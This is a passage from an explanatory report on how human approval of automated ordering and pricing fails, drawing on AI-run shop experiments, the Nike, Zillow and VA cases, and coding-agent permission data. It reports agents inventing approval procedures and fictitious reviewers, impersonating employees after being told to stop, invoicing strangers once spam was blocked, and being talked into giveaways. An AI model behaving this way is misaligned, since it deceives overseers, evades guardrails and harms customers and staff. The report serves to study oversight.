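The agent's tasks also depend on one another, which makes it harder to find a good place for an approval. Suppose a customer asks for a steel paperweight, and the agent promises one for €40. It then finds a supplier that charges €55 and asks a person to approve the purchase. If the person approves, the shop loses €15, and if not, it breaks its promise. In older ordering software, an approval just before the purchase order can stop most mistakes, but here it comes too late because the mistake was the quote, which the customer already has.

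### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, have published the most detailed record of such a shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it with instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

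The agent could search the web, keep notes, change checkout prices and chat with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It decided what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, so every order went through people. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone ever questioned an order, and it describes no approval step for prices or discounts.

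Prices and discounts caused much of the damage. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then made similar requests. The agent quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then bought a large batch and sold it at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Employees also talked it into offering many discount codes and giving away some goods. When one of them questioned a 25 per cent staff discount in a shop where 99 per cent of the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days. The correction existed only in a conversation, whereas a setting corrected in ordinary planning software stays corrected until somebody changes it.

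The agent also missed easy profits. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

For a time, the agent told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. At the end of March it referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never fully established why. The company concluded that it would not hire the agent, but expected better tools and models to fix many of the failures.

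### Checking before quoting

The shop did much better in the second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, although the business had expanded to New York and London. The agent could now browse suppliers' websites, but Anthropic gave it no way to pay so that it would have to check with a person before every purchase. The published results don't include how often that person refused.

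Some of the most effective changes came earlier in the process than this approval. Anthropic instructed the agent to look up costs and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. In the paperweight example, this instruction would have led it to find the €55 supplier before it quoted €40. The inventory system now always displayed what the agent had paid for each item, and a new tool let it collect a customer's money before ordering.

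Anthropic also replaced the model, first with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then with Sonnet 4.5, and the customers grew tired of haggling. Because so much changed at once, the results can't show how much each change contributed. A company could find out by running the same model in several shops and introducing the checks in only half of them.

### An agent with an agent for a boss

Anthropic tried giving the shopkeeper a boss, a second Claude agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and declared that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and the number of free items halved.

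The arrangement may have been less successful than those two figures suggest, because the boss also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. These cost the shop the entire price of an item, whereas a discount may cost only part of it. The boss granted roughly 89 per cent of requests to treat customers leniently, refusing more than 100 and approving about eight times as many. One of its progress reports also gave the amount left to reach a $15,000 sales target as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

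Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the agent acting as its boss. That agent and the one it supervised ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, so the boss was a poor check on the other agent.

For example, when an employee asked to fix a price in advance for onions to be delivered in January, both agents were enthusiastic. The boss drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. Another employee who was reading the conversation then pointed out that an obscure American law from 1958 bans such contracts, and the boss cancelled the plan. Almost any spending limit would have allowed a $260 purchase.

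Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Watching seven vending machines

Andon Labs was running similar shops at other companies. By August 2025 it had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, with total sales of just over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

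According to the report, staff could read almost every conversation with a customer, but they could not keep up with the agents' other output, such as their reasoning, messages to each other and tool use. Andon Labs therefore had other language models read this material in short, overlapping sections and report anything obviously harmful. These models often couldn't tell whether a statement was true, because they saw too little of what had come before. From time to time, another model searched much longer stretches of the record afterwards.

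People did stop some mistakes. A customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked one agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing them, but a human reviewer stopped it.

In another case, an agent announced a happy hour in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,000, against revenue of $40. After someone questioned whether this was viable, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders. Cancelling cost little because nobody had bought a Cybertruck, but a shop whose customers were serious might have had to compensate them.

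Two agents invented approval procedures. One, running on GPT-5, told an Andon Labs employee that it used a program to fill an Amazon shopping cart and then stopped so that a person could press the final button. No such program existed, but the agent kept describing it through several rounds of questions, even giving its name and settings. The other agent claimed that at least two members of a pricing team reviewed every price change, and named four people it had made up.

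A manager who asked either agent how purchases or prices were approved would have received a reassuring but false answer. Companies therefore need a record of approvals that the agent can't write to, such as the payment system's log.

### A shop with a lease

In 2026 Andon Labs moved from fridges to a real shop, Andon Market in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave the agent $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours and hired the staff. It oversees the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

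Early on, the agent ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (April 2026). *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store*, a retail blog post based on press reports, put the shop's revenue by then at only $2,000. One founder said the agent could do each task individually but might lack some strategic ability needed to make a profit. The shop had still not made a profit by August.

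Public statements about human approval don't fully agree. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told USA Today that the agent had "full autonomy" apart from the lease. Moneywise quotes this remark but adds that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. In *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post in the agent's voice, the agent wrote that it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without prior human approval. It said it turned to "the Board" when a tool broke or it was uncertain about strategy.

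These accounts are compatible if the orders for seafood and cards were too small to count as significant, but Andon Labs hasn't published the threshold. With a $500 limit, the agent could spend the whole $100,000 in 200 orders without asking anyone, while a $50 limit would require a person to approve most stock deliveries. The blog post is also weak evidence by itself, given what other agents have said about their approval procedures.

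People were more involved in the shop's best-known decision than the headlines suggest. In August, the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had only issued warnings and arranged training. Andon Labs then asked it to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. The agent recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. As Stan points out, the agent did not decide this on its own. A record that began with the recommendation would show a person approving the agent's idea and omit that Andon Labs had raised the subject.

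Andon Labs formally employs everyone who works in the shop, on guaranteed pay. This protects the staff even when nobody reviews the agent's decisions.

### A café without a stove

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026, managed by an agent called Mona that at first ran on Google's Gemini. Baristas make the coffee, while the agent hires staff, orders supplies and handles most of the other work, according to AP's *The barista is human* (2026). Mona did well at setting up the business, arranging electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor tables.

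Ordering was harder for the agent, which bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explains that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and that when earlier orders fall outside that limit, the agent "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

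Conventional ordering software doesn't have this problem, because it subtracts the current stock from every order, as in the lasagne example. The agent could have avoided ordering too many gloves by using such software as a tool instead of relying on its memory, but this would not have prevented every mistake. The agent also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes this story from Andon Labs' account, along with one about 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes that the agent bought for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

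The baristas knew at once that the eggs were useless, but they saw the order only when it arrived. An Andon Labs employee who lives nearby handles the till and technical problems but rarely visits, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The published accounts mention no spending limit. The baristas knew the kitchen, and having them review each day's orders before the agent placed them would have taken little effort.

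The agent also emailed the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would respond faster to a person. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same again under another colleague's name, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports. A human reviewer had stopped the email to MIT a year earlier, but in this case telling the agent to stop did not work.

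By June, the agent's funds had fallen from 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, to 18,486 kronor. Some of the money went on opening the café, so the drop overstates the loss in a normal month. Andon Labs had meanwhile switched the agent to GPT 5.5. Nextgov/FCW's reporter described it as more of a busybody after the change, and it now checked stock down to the last box. Even so, most of the menu was unavailable on the day of the interview, and the agent had not ordered any cinnamon buns. One visit is not enough to tell whether the new model orders better.

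Better ordering may not be enough to make the café profitable. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the model often cost at least as much as the café took in that day.

### Comments on each order or general guidance

The café's baristas could have commented on each order or told the agent in advance how the café works. *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, the experiment that compared language models, classical ordering formulas and people, included both arrangements, with a person either commenting on each of the model's decisions or giving only general guidance.

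General guidance suits knowledge that applies for a long time. A barista could tell the agent once that students leave in June, and the agent could use that fact in every order that month if somebody stored it where the agent would find it. Comments on each order can catch problems that nobody anticipated. Few people would think to warn a café manager not to buy eggs when the café has no stove, but almost any barista would object on seeing the order.

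Comments take far more time, however, especially if they cover everything an agent does. In July 2026 the research company Bottleneck Labs let an agent run a small app business for 24 hours. The company's *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* reports that the agent used its tools 1,129 times, or about once every 77 seconds. Reviewing each use for 30 seconds would have taken more than nine hours. The business earned nothing new that day, and its balance fell from $350 to $250.50.

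Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had avoided the problem by fixing their agents' sequence of tasks in advance.

### Businesses with nobody in charge

Two experiments in late 2026 removed human approval almost entirely. In one, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents on different models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. One agent, running on the Chinese model Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that the service providers blocked them. It then switched to invoicing strangers, through the payment company Stripe, for work it had not done. The invoices totaled $12,431, and the researchers voided them immediately.

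Blocking the emails therefore moved the problem to another channel, much as Anthropic's boss agent cut discounts but handed out refunds. A guardrail has to cover the result the company wants to avoid, such as unsolicited contact with strangers, because an agent with many tools can usually find another way to reach it.

In the other experiment, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each devised and started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each. The rules were stricter. They banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The businesses opened on 30 November, and all 15 lost money.

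| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and took the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Claude Fable 5.2 found real demand, mainly for same-day funeral programmes and for reports that builders need for energy permits. But it lost $1,013 in total, which implies that it spent about $1,700 to earn about $700. Each model had five businesses and just over three days of trading, so the ranking could easily change in a second run.

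The losses also exclude the cost of running the models. At Bottleneck Labs, running seven agents for three days cost about $2,800, compared with $360 in purchases. At the same rate of $400 per agent, running the models for the 15 businesses would have cost another $6,000, more than twice their trading losses. However, the two experiments used different models, and the real figure could be much lower.

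Results in simulation are far better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run a simulated vending machine for a year, the slightly older GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of $15,515. The simulation provides customers, whereas the real businesses had to find theirs through advertising. A company that tests an agent only in simulation may therefore learn how well it handles stock but not whether it can make sales.

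The three models also differed in which tasks they referred to people. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but GPT-6.2 Astra still filed 21 requests for it and refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the others passed to a person, and twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date. All three had the same rules and tools, so if a company lets its agent decide when to ask for approval, switching models can change how much its staff approve, even if its settings stay the same.

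## Failures, and where the people were

The businesses that agents ran in Andon Labs' latest experiment lost less than $300 each on average. Older kinds of planning software have been involved in far larger losses. Nike lost about $100 million in sales after a planning system sent the wrong orders to its factories in 2000. The property company Zillow lost $881 million in 2021 on a business that used algorithms to buy homes. Both companies employed people to plan orders or check prices.

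People can fail to prevent a loss for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Adding a reviewer can help if nobody looks at a decision before it takes effect, but not if managers already ignore the reviewers they have.

### A textbook and a penny sale

In 2011, two pricing programs raised the price of a textbook above $23 million. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention the case in their Zara study as an example of what can happen when algorithms set prices by tracking competitors.

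Such programs can push each other's prices up even if both work as intended. Suppose one bookseller's program always charges 1 per cent less than a rival, and the rival's program always charges 25 per cent more than the first seller because customers trust the rival more (the percentages are invented). Each rule is reasonable alone, but together they multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, in every round. If both programs update once a day, a $100 book costs more than $23 million after 58 days.

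Either seller could have prevented this by setting a maximum price. Limiting the size of each change would only have slowed the rise. With a limit of 8 per cent a week, the default in RealPage's auto-accept, the price would still have passed $23 million in a little over three years. The cost was probably small, because nobody was likely to buy the book at that price and the sellers lost only what they might have earned at a normal one.

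A price that is far too low does more damage, because customers respond to it at once. In 2014, a fault in repricing software, which adjusts online sellers' prices automatically, put thousands of products on sale for £0.01. According to Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, the fault cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

A seller who checked prices every morning might have found the stock already gone. A minimum price, such as what the seller had paid for each item, would have blocked the sales at any hour. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca don't say how either episode ended, but in both, a simple guardrail would have worked better than a reviewer, because the errors happened quickly and were extreme enough for software to recognise easily.

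### Nike's missing orders

The errors at Nike were harder to recognise because large orders for shoes are normal there. Nike plans its production centrally, in Oregon. In 1999 it began installing software from i2 Technologies, with one program to forecast demand and another to plan which shoes to make. The two programs used different business rules and stored their data in different formats. Nike also chose to run them with its old order systems instead of waiting for the new ones it was about to install.

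The software ignored some orders and duplicated others. Asian factories received orders for thousands too many Air Garnett basketball shoes and thousands too few Air Jordans. CIO's *Nike Rebounds* describes these faults based partly on court documents from shareholders who sued the two companies, so some details are allegations.

The about 200 Nike planners who used such systems were the obvious people to catch the mistake. But the forecasting program deleted order data six to eight weeks after entry, so planners couldn't look up what they had asked each factory to produce. Because manufacturing took nine months, the record could disappear long before the shoes arrived. The software also sometimes took a minute to record one entry, and Nike has conceded that it didn't train the planners adequately before the system went live.

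Retailers committed to their orders six months in advance, so planners could have found the surplus of Air Garnetts by comparing those commitments with the factory orders. But they needed a record of the factory orders to make the comparison.

After Nike discovered the problem, programmers and business staff moved data between the two programs by hand, as often as once a week. Consultants built databases to bypass parts of the software. Nike says it had solved the problems by November 2000. But when the losses became public early the next year, eWeek reported that the company expected to need another six to nine months to fix the system.

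Nike estimated the lost revenue at $80 million to $100 million. Baseline reports that its quarterly profit was $97 million, at least $48 million below its forecast, and CIO reports that the share price fell by 20 per cent. Nike's chairman, Phil Knight, complained that this was what the company got for its $400 million. That was the budget for a much larger software project, and Nike says it spent only $10 million of it on the i2 system. i2 blamed the way Nike had customised the software.

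In spring 2001, Nike moved most of its shoe planning to a system that relied more on actual orders and less on forecasts. Nike still forecast demand, but CIO reports that people now checked whether the results made sense. They trusted the models more for products that sold reliably and their own judgement more for new or volatile ones. The experiment at the American car-parts retailer supports this division of labour.

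### Contracts marked "munchable"

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers, the dispute is about whether staff had enough time and information to review an AI tool's recommendations. The tool came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. In March 2025, DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia finished the first version on his second day in the job. It used a language model to classify the VA's contracts with private companies as essential or inessential, and labelled the inessential ones "MUNCHABLE".

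ProPublica, which obtained the code and the flagged contracts from a source, found serious errors. The model read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Its instructions were to spare "direct patient care," with no explanation of how the VA works or which contracts the law requires, so it marked a core part of the department's own purchasing system as inessential. In a separate analysis of the instructions, ProPublica found that nearly all of the model's justifications mentioned direct patient care in some form.

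The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia put them at the top of a list he gave to VA employees. Some of the mistakes should have been easy to spot. A thousand contracts at $34 million each come to $34 billion, and public databases contained the correct values. Lavingia says VA staff later corrected such errors, so at least some staff were checking.

The department says its employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed contracts several times before deciding to cancel or reduce them. Lavingia also says that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. He compared blindly following his code to following driving directions into a lake.

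Others doubt that the review was thorough. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. When DOGE had proposed cancellations earlier in the year, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract. One internal email limited the defence to 255 characters, or about 40 words, which is hardly enough to explain why a hospital needs a particular piece of equipment. But these limits predate Lavingia's tool, so they are weak evidence of how staff treated its list. CDO Magazine's *Lawmakers Question VA’s Use of AI to Cancel Contracts* (2025) reports that leading Democrats on the veterans' committees believed the process lacked individual human review.

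People could have reviewed the list carefully. At an hour per contract, 50 people could have examined 2,000 contracts in a 40-hour week. The same group would have needed about nine months to review all of the department's 76,000 contracts, but a presidential order had given agencies 30 days.

ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts the tool flagged. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The department might have cancelled some of them without the tool, since it was reviewing all its contracts anyway.

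The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, while Democratic members of the Senate committee counted 655, ProPublica later reported. If all 600 came from the tool's list, the department accepted about 30 per cent of its recommendations. If only the two dozen did, it accepted about 1 per cent. Either figure suggests that staff did not simply approve the whole list, but neither shows whether they rejected the right contracts. The case shows that the tool was bad, but the quality of the human review is still in dispute. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate, according to ProPublica.

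### When everything looks like an exception

Reviewers can also run out of time because conditions change. In March 2020, forecasting models trained on past sales had no data from a lockdown, and planners had little relevant experience either.

Exception review works especially badly during a sudden change of this kind. In an invented example, a supermarket planner is responsible for 10,000 order lines a week, and a rule flags the 1 per cent that look unusual. At 30 seconds each, checking those 100 lines takes 50 minutes. Then schools and offices close, people cook at home, and the rule flags 40 per cent of lines. Checking all 4,000 would take more than 33 hours, so the planner would probably have to approve most of them in a batch, in the weeks when the forecasts are worst.

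The damage can also continue after shops return to normal. If nobody marks the panic buying of tinned tomatoes as exceptional, the software may treat it as a seasonal pattern and order too many the following spring.

People can also stop the system, as Zillow did when it paused home purchases at the start of the pandemic. It resumed them in May 2020 and by August was buying again in every market where it had operated before. Fortune (2022) reports that Zillow, like many companies, had expected a slump, but the summer brought the start of a historic boom. The pause cost Zillow only the profit on homes it didn't buy, whereas buying through a slump would have left it with homes worth less than it had paid.

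### Zillow's price checkers

Zillow launched Zillow Offers, the business that paused, in 2018. It made offers to homeowners, then carried out light repairs on the homes it bought and resold them. Zillow wanted the profit or loss on each home to stay within about 2 per cent and planned to earn money from fees and related services.

At first, people had a large part in setting the prices Zillow offered for homes. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, local estate agents worked out their own figure, which Zillow compared with the algorithm's, and property experts at headquarters vetted the offers. Zillow later cut back both groups to get offers out faster. In February 2021 it began to use the Zestimate, the automatic estimate on its website, as an initial offer in some markets. Analysts still priced many homes, and inspectors still visited before a final offer.

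By then, house prices were rising faster than Zillow's models predicted. Its offers were too low, so it was making more money per home than planned but buying too few. Managers responded with Project Ketchup, a pun on catching up with Opendoor, a larger rival.

The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), from investors who sued Zillow, gives the most detailed description of what happened next. It alleges that the company added automatic increases to the prices that its algorithm and analysts had calculated. A former data scientist said that the first increase raised offers by about 4 per cent on average, and that by July the total was 7 to 8 per cent.

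Managers were right that Zillow's offers were too low, but they raised them too much. In the first quarter of 2021, Zillow made a return of about 5.5 per cent on each home before interest. If it had paid 4 per cent more, the return would have been roughly 1.5 per cent, which was within its target. With offers 7.5 per cent higher, it would have lost about 2 per cent even if the market had stayed as strong.

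A former analyst who priced homes said the system added an amount to his valuations that he could not change, though he could change other values in his spreadsheet. In one case he valued a home at $800,000, and the system added $75,000. The additions started at around $10,000 and later reached as much as $100,000. They affected about a tenth of offers at first and about nine tenths by September.

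The analyst complained to his manager, who he said never followed up. Colleagues complained to the machine-learning team in an internal chat, but the team insisted that the additions were correct. When the data scientist asked about the risk of overpaying, his supervisor told him that someone else was making the decisions and that Zillow had a greater appetite for risk.

If these accounts are accurate, the analysts really reviewed the prices, saw a problem and said so, but the offer changed after they had finished. Zillow could truthfully have said that an analyst had reviewed such a home. Similarly, landlords could truthfully have said that a person had reviewed the rents they set with RealPage's software.

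The analyst's evidence has weaknesses. He is anonymous, and the investors' lawyers chose which of his statements to use. Zillow judged his work partly by the accuracy of his valuations, so he had a reason to blame the additions. He also said that whenever he investigated a home that had failed to sell, he found it would have sold at his price. Homes that sold quickly despite an addition would not have been in that sample.

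Other reports support the general picture, though they may rely on some of the same people. The complaint quotes The Wall Street Journal as reporting that the system routinely overruled analysts. Inman (2021) repeats what an employee in southern California told Business Insider, that Zillow was buying 74 per cent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives wanted 50 to 60 per cent. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said. Owners often know their homes better than a distant buyer does, so such a high rate should have made managers suspect that the offers were too generous.

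Zillow's explanation was that house prices had proved much harder to forecast than it expected. Fortune also reports problems with the accuracy of the algorithm's predictions, and cites analysts who thought Zillow had believed its own inflated figures. Bloomberg Businessweek, relying on employees, competitors and others who dealt with the company, concludes that people had "turned up the dials" and that the data and code were not to blame.

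Both explanations could be partly right. The analyst believed the additions reflected the machine-learning team's forecast of what homes would be worth in 60 to 90 days, though he couldn't say exactly why he believed this. If he was right, the additions came partly from a bad software prediction and partly from managers' decision to rely on it, and the investors' account, that people simply overrode a good algorithm, would be incomplete.

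### What stopped the buying

Zillow stopped buying homes because it had more than it could handle. It bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 in the third quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021). Contractors couldn't repair homes fast enough, and some turned down Zillow's work because its rivals paid more.

It had typically owned the homes it sold in March for about 50 days, compared with 84 days for those it sold in October. One employee said that each home cost $225 a day to hold. At that rate, the extra 34 days would add $7,650 per home.

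In mid-October, Zillow stopped making new offers for the rest of the year and blamed shortages of workers and supplies. Analysts at KeyBanc then found that two thirds of the Zillow listings they examined were priced below what the company had paid. On 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about 2,000 jobs.

Zillow Group wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter of 2021 and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Resale prices were better than it had feared, and GeekWire reports that the write-downs for the two quarters came to $405 million. The segment that included home buying lost $881 million before tax that year, according to Zillow Group.

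The court case lasted much longer than the business. In October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay investors $212.5 million to settle it (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The settlement still needs a court's approval, and if it is approved, there will be no trial to test what the former employees said.

### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

Discussions of automation return to a small number of well-known failures. More than 20 years after Nike's troubles, Feddersen still cites them as a reason people might want the final say over software. Examples are scarce partly because companies seldom publish their mistakes. A failure is most likely to become public when a listed company has to explain a large loss, somebody sues or leaks documents, or the result is absurd, such as a textbook priced at $23 million.

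Errors that reviewers catch rarely become public. Suppose planning systems make 1,000 serious errors in a year and reviewers catch 990 of them. If newspapers report the other ten, human approval will have failed in every published case, even though it caught 99 per cent of the errors. Published failures therefore show some of the ways approval fails, but not how often it does.

Lawsuits also affect which causes people hear about. To win a case like the one against Zillow, investors must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. In *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington allowed most of the claims to proceed and accepted that it could consider the former employees' statements. Lawyers therefore have reason to look for employees who warned their managers. If nobody at Zillow had noticed the high prices,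 the company might have lost just as much money, but investors would have had a weaker case and the public would know less about the failure. Employees also object to many decisions that turn out well, but few reporters ask about those.

Slow losses attract even less attention. The public knows about the car-parts merchants' costly overrides only because researchers measured their effect. The agent-run shops are unusual because Anthropic and Andon Labs set them up to learn from mistakes, so the companies have published some of the errors that people stopped, such as the email to MIT about licensing algorithms.

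The table sorts the cases by cause. Zillow's losses in 2021 had two causes. Managers raised the offers too far, and then they didn't act on the analysts' objections.

| Case | Where the people were | Cause | Reported or likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, 2011 | Sellers had left the price to software | Nobody placed to look | Probably only lost sales |
| Penny prices, 2014 | Sellers had left prices to software | Nobody placed to look | Up to £100,000 for a small seller |
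| Nike, 2000–2001 | Planners couldn't look up earlier factory orders | Too little information | About $100 million in sales |
| Pandemic forecasts, 2020 | Planners had no comparable period to learn from | Too little information, and probably too little time | For Zillow, profit on homes it didn't buy |
| VA contracts, 2025 | Staff reviewed the tool's list, but how thoroughly is in dispute | Too little time or information, according to critics | At least two dozen flagged contracts cancelled, not all necessarily because of the tool |
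| Zillow, 2021 | Analysts objected, and managers had raised the offers | Objections overruled; people made the system worse | $881 million segment loss |

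## What this shows about overseeing more capable agents

The studies of planners, merchants and property managers partly explain why human approval fails. How far their findings apply to more capable agents depends on whether the same causes are present.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves people worse prepared for the rest, because they lose practice at the routine work but still have to step in when something rare and difficult happens. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight they require. Green also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and shift the blame for errors to junior staff. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend both critiques to AI agents in *AI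 Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

The best current data on human approval come from coding agents, which write and run software. Many of them ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and the companies that make them can count how often users grant it. Coding differs from ordering stock in that a developer often sees within minutes whether a program works and can usually restore an earlier version of a file, though a single bad command can delete a database.

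### More requests than anyone can read

A planner with 2,000 order lines can't examine each one, and an agent that acts every minute or so creates the same problem. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 69 per cent thought line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents wrote. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked practitioners how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default.

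According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. As with the invented store orders, that rate doesn't show whether anyone checks the requests. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, once per session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent.

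Anthropic published this result to justify replacing approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in a low catch rate. The testers' own files were not at risk, so developers protecting their own work would probably do better. But even if those developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

People don't have to read everything if they can tell which requests matter. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 per cent of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 per cent said they look harder at unexpected ones. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of single requests but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Rejecting a plan suggests that the user has read it, even if they just prefer another approach.

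Other survey results cast doubt on how well people direct their attention. Wu and colleagues found that developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

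The volume of approvals is a strong reason not to ask people to approve every step, but a weaker reason not to ask them to approve a few large decisions a day, which is closer to what an area manager does with purchase orders.

### Permissions that keep growing

Users of coding agents widen their auto-accept limits without the pressure that RealPage's staff allegedly put on landlords to do so. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

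Many users also grant permanent permissions. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking for approval, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which in practice allows almost anything. A developer may write one to stop the agent asking about a harmless test, but the same rule also permits a script that deletes files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this trade-off for "always allow" settings in general, which reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

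*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Since people rarely report sessions that went well, these figures don't show how risky it is to let an agent act without asking.

Growing trust can be reasonable, for example when a planner has watched a system order well for a year. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 9 per cent of its steps, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for problems. That can work if the problems are visible and develop slowly enough for someone to stop them.

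But a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. By the rule of three used for audits, 750 sessions without a disaster are compatible with a rate of one disaster in every 250 sessions. If 1,000 employees with that record each ran another 750 sessions, the company could face as many as 3,000 disasters, even if each employee had drawn reasonable conclusions from their own experience. The true rate is probably far lower, but no single employee's record can establish that. The company could learn much more by pooling the records.

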